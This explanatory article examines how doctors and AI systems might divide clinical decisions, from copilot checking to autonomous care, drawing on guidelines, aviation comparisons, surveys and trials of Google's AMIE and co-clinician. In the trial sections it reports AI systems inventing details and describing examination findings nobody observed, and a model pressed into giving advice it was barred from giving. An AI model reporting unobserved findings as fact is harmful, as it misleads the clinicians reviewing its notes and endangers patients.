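# Doctors and AI in clinical decisions: the copilot model and the case for AI acting without a doctor

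## How a doctor and an AI can divide a clinical decision

Doctors have used computers in clinical decisions for decades, mostly for narrow tasks such as warning that two drugs interact. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text, can help with almost every part of a decision. They can question a patient, list the conditions that might explain the symptoms, propose tests and draft a prescription. On many tests of diagnosis and treatment planning, LLMs now match or beat doctors.

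Under the copilot model, AI advises the doctor or checks the doctor's work, and the doctor makes the decision and is responsible for it. Some people instead want AI to see patients itself, under medical supervision that loosens as evidence accumulates, and some expect AI alone to give the best care for certain tasks. People tend to blur these positions by using "copilot" both when the doctor does nearly everything and when the doctor does little more than watch.

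### The steps of a clinical decision

The US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a standard account, describes diagnosis as a cycle. The clinician gathers information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis, and repeats these steps until the explanation is good enough to act on. The information comes from the history (what the patient reports, past illnesses, current medicines), a physical examination, tests and other clinicians. Early on, the working diagnosis is usually a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The clinician then chooses a management plan, which covers the patient's tests, treatment, referral and follow-up. Treatment can start before the diagnosis is certain. The patient's response is further evidence, so the clinician may reconsider the diagnosis at follow-up.

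Some steps go wrong more often than others. In laboratory testing, more errors arise when a clinician picks the test or interprets the result than during the chemical analysis, which causes few of them. Primary care clinicians report uncertainty about which laboratory test to order in roughly 15% of diagnostic encounters.

Suppose a woman of 58 has had chest discomfort on and off for three days. The last bout woke her eight hours ago, lasted twenty minutes and left her sweating. She feels well now and thinks it is indigestion. A doctor in England could turn to *Recent-onset chest pain of suspected cardiac origin* (2010, last updated 2016), a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). The history should establish when the pain last came, how long it lasted, whether it spread to the arms, back or jaw, and what other symptoms came with it. Pain that lasts more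 than fifteen minutes or comes with marked sweating may indicate acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attack and unstable angina. The doctor examines her for signs of a failing circulation, fluid on the lungs, or another cause such as a tear in the aorta. The differential diagnosis therefore starts with acute coronary syndrome, followed by other dangerous possibilities such as a clot in the lung, with acid reflux much lower.

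The main tests are an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A normal ECG does not rule out the syndrome. NICE also says a qualified person should review the ECG even when the machine has interpreted it. This is a small and fairly old example of dividing a decision between software and a clinician.

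The urgency of her referral then depends on her ECG. A patient with a suspected coronary syndrome who had pain in the last twelve hours but is now pain-free and has a normal ECG needs urgent same-day assessment. If the ECG is abnormal or unavailable, NICE recommends sending the same patient to hospital as an emergency. Follow-up means watching for more pain and repeating the ECG until there is a firm diagnosis.

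### From fixed alerts to language models

Older decision-support software enters this cycle at one or two points, typically when the doctor orders a drug. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) explains that experts write the software's rules in IF-THEN form. For example, if the record lists a penicillin allergy and the doctor orders a penicillin, the software shows a warning. The warning appears every time the condition holds, whether or not it is useful for that patient, and doctors learn to click past it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Many of those overrides were sound, since the share that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. But repeated false alarms can make overriding automatic, according to *Identifying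 false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), and clinicians then miss the alerts that matter.

An LLM can read ordinary clinical notes and does not need a rule for each situation, so it can comment on a combination nobody foresaw, such as three days' discomfort, sweating at night and no ECG. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) describes an early version of such a tool, used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. When the clinician clicked a button, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the symptoms, vital signs and history in the record and returned the kind of advice a consultant might give, such as a differential diagnosis, further tests, a referral or treatment. The clinician could follow it or ignore it. However, an LLM's mistakes are harder to spot than a misfiring alert, and *A roadmap for medical large language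 models* (2026) warns that plausible suggestions given without context can sway a clinician's judgment.

Dinc and Ardic also distinguish software that recommends actions from software that carries them out. An AI agent, a system that plans a series of steps and uses other software to carry them out, can look up the woman's old ECGs and calculate her risk. With the right permissions, it could also book the referral. Dinc and Ardic want a clinician to approve any high-impact step.

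### What pilots mean by a copilot

An airliner's two pilots are captain and copilot by rank and, separately, pilot flying and pilot monitoring by task. SKYbrary's *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)* explains that the captain decides before each flight who will fly it, or which parts of it. The other pilot handles the radio, reads the checklists and cross-checks what the pilot flying does, which is one of the main reasons for having two pilots. The captain is responsible for the safety of the flight in either role. Becker and Ayton's *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (2024) reports that crews normally swap roles from one flight to the next, so the copilot flies about half the time.

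"Copilot" is a rank, and either the captain or the copilot may be flying the plane. Just as a captain can monitor while the copilot lands, a doctor could keep full authority over a case while an AI took the history and proposed the plan. Insisting that doctors stay in command therefore leaves open how much of the work they should do.

Aviation also offers some evidence on whether it is safer for the senior or the junior partner to act while the other checks. Becker and Ayton analysed 841 accidents and serious incidents from 2000 to 2020 and found significantly more of them, and more deaths, when the captain was flying and the copilot monitoring. They suggest that junior pilots hesitate to challenge a captain, and that flying and commanding together can overload one person. Investigators listed the captain's suppression of other crew members' concerns as a contributing factor in the 1977 Tenerife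 collision, which killed 583 people. The comparison is imperfect because captains choose who flies, and some airports and some kinds of bad weather require the captain at the controls. Still, a doctor who treats while an AI checks is much like a captain who flies while a junior pilot monitors. An LLM has no career to risk by challenging the doctor, but the doctor can still ignore its warning.

### Five ways to divide the work

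The table shows how the main arrangements would apply to the woman with chest discomfort. She can refuse the advice in all of them.

| Arrangement | Who gathers the facts | Who decides | Who else can stop the decision | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor decides, AI checks | Doctor | Doctor | Nobody; the AI can only delay it | Doctor |
| AI drafts, doctor signs | Doctor, with AI reading the record | Doctor, by signing | Nobody once the doctor has signed | Doctor |
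| AI gives a first or second opinion | Doctor | Doctor, with two opinions in view | Nobody | Doctor |
| AI deals with the patient, doctor monitors | AI | AI, or the doctor if approval comes first | The doctor, if he or she looks in time | Open to dispute between doctor, clinic and maker |
| AI acts alone and escalates | AI | AI, including whether to call a human | Nobody, unless the AI escalates | Open to dispute, with no treating doctor to point to |

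When the doctor decides and the AI checks, the doctor sees the woman in person and goes through all the steps. Suppose the doctor records acid reflux and is about to prescribe an antacid. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes Penda's later system, which runs in the background and checks the record at set points, such as after the clinician enters the history and examination. It shows green for no action, yellow for advice, and red for a warning the clinician must review before going on. Pain at night with sweating and no ECG should trigger a red warning. The earlier version ran only when the clinician clicked on it, so it could help only those who thought to ask. Both versions work from the record, so if the doctor never asked about sweating, the check runs without that information.

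In one arrangement, the AI writes the assessment and the referral letter, and the doctor edits and signs them. The decision is still formally the doctor's, but the doctor now starts from a finished answer. If the draft reads "probable reflux, review in two weeks", the doctor has to notice what is missing from it.

An AI can also give a full opinion of its own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had some clinicians see the AI's differential diagnosis and next steps before giving their own, and had others give theirs first. The software then showed the two opinions side by side and marked where they disagreed. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), trainee general practitioners in Germany typically told interviewers that they formed their own view and then used an LLM as a cross-check. Here the doctor would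 see "reflux" next to "possible acute coronary syndrome" and would have to settle on one.

Most medical bodies mean these three arrangements when they speak of a copilot. In all three, the doctor is in the loop, meaning a doctor must approve each AI decision before it takes effect. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", and one of its officials, quoted in Lubell's *How health AI can be a physician’s “co-pilot” to improve care*, calls AI an "additive co-pilot" to the clinicians who decide.

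Now suppose the woman stays at home and uses an app. The AI asks the questions and tells her what to do, while a doctor monitors her conversation and perhaps several others. The AI is the pilot flying. It may take a good history, but it cannot listen to her chest or record an ECG. Under NICE's rule, she should go to hospital as an emergency because she has had pain in the last twelve hours and no ECG is available. If the AI gives her this advice at once, and the doctor can step in or review it afterwards, the doctor is on the loop. If the doctor must approve the advice first, the doctor is in the loop and the woman has to wait. An hour's wait could matter a great deal for her, though it would hardly matter for someone with a mild rash.

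In the last arrangement, the AI acts alone on cases within set limits and escalates the rest to a human clinician. Chest pain with sweating should fall outside the limits of any such system, so the AI should stop and get the patient to emergency care. The weakness of this arrangement is that no doctor reviews the choice of whether to escalate, which is itself a clinical decision. If the AI mistakes her pain for indigestion, no clinician hears about the case until she seeks help again.

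Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol have proposed that an AI could clear normal scans by itself and send only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. The Radiological Society of North America reports in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that their proposal also includes two arrangements that split each case by stage, with either the AI or the radiologist going first. Rajpurkar and Topol expect a single hospital to switch between arrangements. A trauma centre might let AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and have doctors go first when it is teaching residents.

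Autonomous AI is AI whose clinical decisions take effect without a doctor reviewing the case first. By this definition, an AI with a doctor on the loop is autonomous. Autonomous systems differ in how soon a doctor reviews the case, if one ever does. Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, puts the far end of this range in a separate category, where humans set the guardrails and govern the system but no longer deal with each transaction. The analytics company Healthmonix summarised his scheme after a meeting in May 2026.

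Official labels do not match these terms neatly. The AMA publishes the codes that US doctors use to report their services, and AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which its editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts medical software into three classes. Assistive software presents relevant data, augmentative software derives something new such as a risk score, and autonomous software interprets the case and reaches a conclusion. The autonomous class has three levels of its own:

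- At Level I the software recommends, and a doctor must accept or reject the recommendation.
- At Level II the action goes ahead unless a doctor cancels it beforehand.
- At Level III the software starts the action itself and continues until a doctor intervenes.

A product can therefore be labeled "autonomous" in the United States and still do nothing without a doctor's approval, because Level I keeps the doctor in the loop. Levels II and III put the doctor on the loop, and they differ in whether the doctor can object before or after the action starts. The classes affect how doctors report AI services and how insurers pay for them. There was one AI-classified code in 2021, and 43 have been accepted since then, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* (2026).

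### Where the comparison fails

A human copilot holds a licence and can land the aircraft alone if the captain collapses. Becker and Ayton note that all professional pilots, whatever their rank, train in the same competencies and are assessed on them every year. An LLM that advises from a doctor's notes cannot take over in this way if the doctor leaves the room, because it cannot examine the patient or take her blood. It also has no licence to lose if its advice was bad.

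Aviation researchers have also studied what happens when the second pilot is absent. Aircraft manufacturers proposed that on long flights one pilot could sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone with more automation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on the idea and concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, safety equal to that of a two-pilot crew "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The underlying study, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), drew on simulator experiments, a survey and interviews with industry, and found no technical or procedural substitute for the cross-check between two pilots. In one simulated flight, the lone pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the error went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together.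 A second pilot also notices more kinds of signs that a colleague is unwell than current sensors can detect.

Crews in the simulator had trouble working as a team again after one pilot's rest was interrupted, partly because that pilot had just woken up and partly because the pilot had gone so long without following the flight. A doctor at a monitoring desk is not usually groggy, but probably faces the second problem when an AI calls them into a case halfway through, because they have to reconstruct the case under pressure.

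The European result is limited because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of all the systems they planned. It also means only that equal safety was not demonstrated, not that smaller crews would be dangerous. EASA responded that new cockpit technology must be shown to help in ordinary two-pilot flying before the agency considers smaller crews.

European rules require two pilots on any commercial turbojet, whereas a patient with chest discomfort commonly sees one doctor, and nobody cross-checks the decision as it happens. An AI that checks the doctor adds that cross-check, while an AI that acts alone replaces one unchecked decision-maker with another. The European study compared one pilot with two, so it is not evidence about whether a doctor or an AI, each working alone, would make fewer mistakes.

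## The case for keeping the doctor in command

The main American medical bodies want doctors to keep making clinical decisions even where AI performs well. The American College of Physicians (ACP) represents specialists in internal medicine and had 163,000 members in August 2026, by its own count (ACP, 2026). In its position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024), the ACP accepts that AI may sometimes outperform clinicians but still wants a physician's training and observations to remain central to care. People who hold this view therefore need reasons other than accuracy on tests, and they give several.

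### What the medical bodies want

The ACP shares the AMA's preference for the term "augmented intelligence", since both want AI to enhance human thinking and leave the decision with a person. ACP (2024) wanted AI "limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". The AMA reports that its delegates voted in June 2026 that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the delegates also want clinical AI to work within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction. In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the AMA says that AI cannot be licensed.

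Both bodies leave some room for exceptions. The ACP's 2026 ethics paper accepts autonomous AI for simple, low-risk decisions, provided that its use is rare and a clinician can always join in (epocrates, *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care*, 2026). The AMA's rules for AI agents, released in October 2026, require AI to earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, 2026). The AMA's objection to autonomous AI therefore depends at least partly on what has been proved about AI so far.

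John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, had sounded firmer in August. "Physicians have to be in the loop," he said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, and asked whether people with chest pain would "really want to go to the ER and be treated by an LLM". Chest pain suits his argument because somebody has to examine a patient like the 58-year-old woman and run her tests. His view would be harder to defend for a mild rash or a repeat prescription.

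Whyte was responding to an article in JAMA, the AMA's journal, whose authors expect AI alone to give better care than doctors at many tasks. He doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, which he called "an art". Medicine as a whole may be an art, but a patient who only needs the right diagnosis may not care whether reaching it counts as practising medicine.

The AMA published its fullest statement the same month with the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), a nonprofit that works on health technology. AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) lists five enduring responsibilities of physicians:

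- keeping patients' trust through human connection
- exercising clinical judgment
- leading changes in how medicine works
- overseeing the responsible use of technology
- training future doctors and preserving the profession's expertise

"The objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today," the two organisations write. They expect some work to pass to other staff, patients and technology, and physicians to help decide what moves. Only trust and judgment bear directly on who should decide an individual case, because doctors could lead the profession, train their successors and oversee technology without approving each AI decision. The AMA's *Defining the physician’s role in the digital and AI era of medicine* describes the framework as an initial direction, so a clinic cannot use it to work out whether an AI may renew a prescription alone.

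### What a doctor might add

A medical record contains only what somebody entered or a machine measured. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit, recalls patients whose scans and scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, had not changed. She acted anyway because something worried her. She believes that deferring to the data would have changed the outcome each time. Nothing in that data would have prompted an AI to act.

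This argument justifies keeping the doctor in command only if such unrecorded signs change decisions fairly often and the doctor is there to notice them. A doctor working from a patient's written message has little more to go on than an AI does. Ackerson describes occasions when her instinct was right but doesn't say how often it was wrong. She was also not a doctor, so her experience supports having a skilled person at the bedside, but that person could report what they saw to an AI.

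Doctors can also fit a decision to a patient's life. A blood thinner lowers the risk of some strokes but raises the risk of bleeding. An 85-year-old who dreads a stroke may want it, while another who lives alone and keeps falling may not. *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) gives the ACP's position that AI cannot appreciate a patient's values over time. This argument is strongest for a family doctor who has known the patient for years, and much weaker for an emergency doctor who met the patient ten minutes ago. It also depends on AI being unable to learn the same things by asking.

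*From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), the evidence report DiMe prepared for the framework, argues more broadly that AI's judgment is less reliable when information is incomplete. It cites models that scored 84–90% on tests of medical knowledge but 45–69% on clinical decision-making. It also warns that many systems in the published literature are no longer in use. The gap between these scores is therefore weak evidence about models from late 2026.

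Accountability could be a reason to keep the doctor in command even if AI made fewer mistakes. Ackerson writes that when an algorithm is confidently wrong, "someone has to answer for the outcome". Doctors can lose their licences, which gives them a reason to be careful and gives patients someone to blame. But holding a doctor responsible protects patients only if the doctor had a fair chance of preventing the harm. DiMe concedes that "human in the loop" describes a position in the workflow and does not guarantee real oversight, which requires time, information and the authority to overrule the AI. A doctor who signs hundreds of drafts a day could take the blame for mistakes without making patients any safer.

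The argument also assumes that only the doctor could be held responsible for the harm. However, a clinic or a software company can compensate a patient, and the ACP itself wants developers to be accountable for how their models perform. US malpractice law currently leaves most of the responsibility with the doctor, but legislators could change that.

After Utah began a pilot in which AI prescribes autonomously, Whyte wrote in The Salt Lake Tribune that trust "is not a feature. It is the foundation," as Henry recounts in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. A patient who trusts the doctor may be more willing to mention a drinking problem or accept an unpleasant treatment. The ACP argues that AI cannot form a therapeutic alliance, the relationship in which patient and clinician work toward shared goals. It also cites survey data showing that nearly 60% of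 Americans worried AI would worsen their relationship with clinicians. That worry also applies to doctors who use AI, so it counts against the copilot model too.

In a 2019 survey of 926 people, cited by Daneshvar and colleagues, 95.7% thought it important to know when AI had played a big part in their diagnosis or treatment. An AI service could meet that demand by telling patients plainly what it is and letting them ask for a doctor. Anyone who argues that consent requires a doctor would have to show that patients cannot understand or question the advice without one.

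The last argument is that a doctor may catch the AI's rare failures. An AI learns from data, and AMA leaders argue that human judgment must fill the gap where data are scarce, as with an unusual disease. A doctor who reasons differently from the AI may notice a mistake that a second copy of the AI would repeat, much as a second pilot cross-checks the first. This works only if the doctor and the AI make different mistakes and the doctor can tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice.

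Suppose an AI gets 20 cases in every 1,000 wrong, and a reviewing doctor corrects ten of them. If the doctor also wrongly overrules the AI in ten of the other 980 cases, or about 1%, there are still 20 errors. As the AI improves, the doctor has fewer mistakes to catch, and wrongly overruling it matters more. The doctor could still be worth having if the ten errors prevented would have caused deaths and the ten introduced led to needless blood tests.

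The ACP's own 2024 paper raises a serious problem for this argument. In it, Daneshvar and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, and report that experts are as prone to over-reliance as beginners and that training barely helps. The ACP's 2026 paper adds the risk of deskilling, in which clinicians lose their own ability by relying on a tool. It treats this as an ethical problem because patients suffer if the AI errs and the doctor can no longer notice. Both warnings are reasons to protect doctors' skills, but they also cast doubt on whether a doctor in the loop will catch many of the AI's errors.

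### Wachter's "economy class"

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, is enthusiastic about AI and supports doctors' involvement. In January 2026 he wrote a New York Times essay titled "Stop worrying and let AI help save your life", according to Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). His book *A Giant Leap* followed in February, after a year of interviews with clinicians, developers, ethicists and policymakers, according to Kirkus Reviews' *A Giant Leap*. He calls the spread of AI in health care "the greatest experiment in the history of medicine" in Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026).

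Wachter expects AI-aided doctors to provide the highest tier of care and AI-only care to become medicine's "economy class". Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues summarize his view this way in the JAMA article *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), but they think he has the ranking wrong for cognitive tasks such as diagnosis.

The airline comparison could mean that the tiers of care differ only in comfort, since economy passengers land at the same time as everyone else. Richer patients would then pay for a doctor's company and attention, and poorer patients would be just as healthy without it. The comparison could also mean that adding a doctor improves the treatment itself, in which case patients who can afford only AI would get worse care. Wachter's ranking is an argument for keeping doctors in command only in the second case, which depends on a doctor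 with AI getting better results than AI alone.

Even then, a second-best service could be a large improvement for someone who has no doctor. The AMA and its partners acknowledge in *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role* that too many patients get delayed or limited care. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who has a professional interest in such technology, argues in *A Vision for Healthcare AI in America* that AI has the most to offer people who cannot afford concierge medicine, in which patients pay extra for easy access to a doctor. Requiring a doctor to approve every decision would protect patients from poor AI advice but could leave some without any advice.

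### Why autonomy stayed narrow

In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States about how much freedom AI agents really had. The group included developers, people who fit AI into clinics, and clinicians who use it. The interviews took place between August and December 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. One researcher called current systems "0% autonomous".

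The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping the doctor in command. One professor explained that surgeons distrust a tool when they are "on the hook" for the result. Another had repeatedly asked a multi-agent system which clinical trials one patient could join, and it sometimes listed four and sometimes none. He also said that nobody yet knew which measurements mattered. There were more mundane obstacles too. For example, ordering a wheelchair involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms, so an agent that fills in one form does only a small part of the job.

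Interviewees saw more success with AI in billing, insurance approvals and clinical notes, where mistakes usually do less immediate harm. One described an AI assistant for programming deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses electrodes in the brain. The assistant cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still checked the settings before they took effect. The risk also depends on how easily someone can correct a mistake. A professor of medicine thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where the patient comes back, but not in an emergency room.

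Aránguiz Dias and colleagues go too far in concluding that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical care. DiMe's report lists autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease as already working, and Utah's pilot has since extended autonomy to prescribing. The sample in the Aránguiz Dias study was small, leaned towards technical people, and included no patients and few frontline clinicians who rarely use AI. The consultancy Accenture supported the lead author with a grant.

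The interviews show that liability, paperwork and poor testing can keep AI in a supporting role whether or not a doctor's review improves care. A more consistent model would address the complaint about clinical trials, and new liability rules would address the surgeons' complaint, but neither would affect Ackerson's point about what a clinician notices at the bedside.

### What doctors want, and what they stand to lose

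The AMA's 2026 survey drew nearly 1,700 responses from doctors (AMA, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). The share using AI at work had risen from 38% in 2023 to 81%, and 88% worried about losing skills (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*). Only 17% of those who used AI used it to help with diagnosis (eMarketer, *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*), so most of their experience is with AI as an assistant, often for paperwork or looking things up.

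Sermo, an online network for doctors that also sells surveys, questioned 116 US clinicians within five hours on July 30, 2026, for *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up*. Sermo calls them physicians, although they included nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Nearly all (99%) wanted physicians to have final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. But when asked whether AI could give recommendations directly to patients without a physician's review, 42% said never, 49% would allow it in low-risk or very specific circumstances, and 9% would allow it in most situations. The survey was too small and quick to show much about the whole profession, but it suggests that clinicians can want physicians to have final authority and still let AI handle some cases.

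Critics point out that doctors have an interest in the outcome. If AI could treat patients alone, doctors might lose income, status and jobs. Axios' *Majority of doctors worry about AI driving clinical decisions, survey shows* (2023) listed job security among clinicians' concerns, along with bad recommendations and legal liability. The AMA's framework also gives physicians a central part in deciding which work stays with them. It grew out of a closed-door meeting in May 2026, which DiMe's *Defining the Role of the Physician in the Digital and AI Era* (2026) announced.

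The ACP replies that medicine has a code of ethics and a duty of service that puts patients before self-interest. Doctors can add that their opponents have interests too, since the JAMA authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs the health company Curai Health. Proposals that suit the people making them deserve a close look, though they are not necessarily wrong. The ACP, for instance, wants doctors to spend the time AI saves on longer visits and does not want employers to expect them to see more patients. Longer visits could well improve care for people who already have a doctor, but those still waiting for an appointment would gain more if doctors used some of that time to see them.

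## The case for AI that sees patients under a doctor's supervision

Doctors could see more of the people who are waiting if AI did part of each consultation. *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) cites a World Health Organization forecast of a global shortage of more than 10 million health workers by 2030. The three work at Google DeepMind, one of the main developers of a middle position between the copilot model and autonomous AI, in which the AI may question the patient and do most of the reasoning but a doctor keeps authority over the result. Many who hold this position also expect supervision to loosen one task at a time as evidence accumulates. For example, an AI might renew blood pressure prescriptions alone years before it is allowed to manage chest pain.

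Medicine already gives its trainees independence in stages. They observe first, then work under direct supervision, then under indirect supervision, and finally practise independently. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* points out that a student may be ready to take a history in one situation and need close supervision in another, and applies the same reasoning to AI.

### How AMIE hands a case to a doctor

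AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is Google's research system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a version that talks to the patient without a doctor present. Earlier services kept a doctor involved throughout the chat. At the French company Alan, for example, a doctor must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes. In Google's design, AMIE takes the history when the patient is free, and the doctor reviews it later.

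In return, AMIE may not give individual medical advice. That rules out telling patients what they have, and also recommending a test, drug, referral or change of habits for their particular case. A consultation goes as follows:

1. AMIE asks about the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. It updates a summary as it goes and uses the summary to choose its next question.
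2. Once it has a differential diagnosis, it asks questions that would help to tell the candidates apart. The patient does not see the list.
3. It reads a summary back to the patient, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.
4. It writes a SOAP note, a standard format that covers what the patient reports (subjective), what someone has measured (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
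5. The doctor reads the note, message and transcript side by side, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

A second AI agent screens each of AMIE's replies before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice. The team added it because worried patients press for answers, and a model trained to be helpful may provide them. When an actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE answered that it could not discuss specific possibilities.

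Vedadi and colleagues place the design at Level I of the American Medical Association's scale because nothing happens until a doctor approves it. Taken literally, the ban on referrals would stop AMIE from sending the woman with chest discomfort to hospital, so a clinic would need an exception for emergencies. Doctors who tried the system also complained that it gave them too few ways to escalate care or contact the patient themselves.

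### What the simulated trial found

The team tested the design on 60 vignettes, with actors playing patients and typing to AMIE. The actors repeated each case with an early-career primary care doctor, and again with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. These clinicians were also barred from giving advice. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had taken the history, and independent doctors graded the results.

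| Measure | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct top diagnosis, after review | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overall quality score, after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Reviewing doctor sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

An AI grader scored the diagnoses against each vignette's answer. The human scores probably understate what these clinicians can do, because doctors learn to link history-taking to diagnosis and normally tell patients what they think, and nobody had trained them to withhold it. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the professions.

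Reviewing an AMIE case took a doctor about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text, although the time for full consultations came from an earlier study. The saving probably comes from having the AI do the interview rather than the paperwork. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors rated AI drafts of 24 reports about as good as their own writing but saved no time, because they still had to check everything.

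The reviewing doctors' edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Edits helped more often when a person had taken the history, improving the diagnosis in 20% of the early-career doctors' cases. This may be partly because weaker notes leave more room for improvement. Edits to AMIE's plans tended to improve the follow-up advice but worsen the choice of tests.

Some of the reviewers' work may not have shown up in the grades. They consistently corrected details AMIE had invented, and they often added a warning or moved a patient to more urgent care. They were also new to the task. Even so, the trial gives better support for AMIE's history-taking than for the doctor's review of it.

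### Triadic care and the AI co-clinician

In April 2026 Google DeepMind announced a research programme called AI co-clinician. Its goal is "triadic care", in which an AI helps both patient and doctor, working with the patient "under the clinical authority of their physician". Unlike the 2025 version of AMIE, the co-clinician can see and hear the patient over video and guide an examination.

Google DeepMind's AI co-clinician answers doctors' clinical questions. Karthikesalingam and colleagues report that it made no critical error, whether wrong information or an important omission, in 97 of 98 realistic primary care queries. That is a good score, but with so few queries, the true error rate could plausibly be about 5%. Doctors who compared answers blind preferred its answers to those of rival tools, including a version of GPT-5.4 with web search, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's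 "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*.

When it sees patients, the system splits the work between two agents, because it must reply quickly in conversation but needs more time to reason about a diagnosis. The Talker speaks with the patient and watches for signs such as laboured breathing. The Planner works in the background, keeps track of possible diagnoses and missing information, and tells the Talker what to ask or examine next.

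In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) tested the co-clinician in simulated video calls. Ten hospital doctors in training played the patients in 120 calls based on 20 vignettes. They spoke to the co-clinician, a version of it without the Planner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and experienced primary care doctors, and graded the calls. The co-clinician beat the version without the Planner in every category.

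The co-clinician matched the doctors at deciding how urgently a patient needed care, with both scoring about 92%. The doctors did better at physical examination (73% against 51%), at spotting red flags, meaning signs of a dangerous condition (87% against 67%), and at choosing treatment steps (88% against 69%). GPT-Realtime scored only 20% on red flags. Across 140 comparisons, seven for each vignette, the doctors won 72 and the AI 19, with 49 ties. DeepMind announced that the AI was comparable to or better than doctors in 68 of 140 areas, 49 of which were ties.

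One vignette involved unstable angina, a possible diagnosis for the woman with chest discomfort. The co-clinician told the patient to go to the emergency room but ended the call early and would not name the next tests, such as an ECG and troponin. Those lapses would do the woman little harm, since the hospital would run the tests anyway. More seriously, the co-clinician failed to screen properly for self-harm in a case of depression.

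Shah and colleagues also describe "contextual completion", an error in which the AI sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had observed, apparently because they fitted the expected diagnosis. This is especially a problem for delayed review, because a doctor who reads "no tenderness" in a note has to go back to the recording to find out whether anyone examined the patient's abdomen. They recommend that such systems label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred.

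The doctors soon lost their lead to a video version of AMIE with a third agent devoted to watching and listening. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) reports that, over 100 vignettes, the system scored 83% on checklists written for each case, against 68% for ten primary care doctors. Its top diagnosis was right in 91% of cases, against 77% for the doctors, and it scored 74% on observation and examination, against their 47%.

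Those numbers exaggerate how far the AI improved relative to doctors in a few months. Doctors scored 73% on examination in the first study and 47% in the second, so the two tests differed in difficulty, grading or the doctors who took part. Doctors in the August study often asked questions when they could have guided an examination. AMIE also did badly on some signs in separate automated tests, scoring 3% on nystagmus (involuntary eye movement) and 24% on tremor. But simulations now give little support to the general claim that doctors are better at video consultations.

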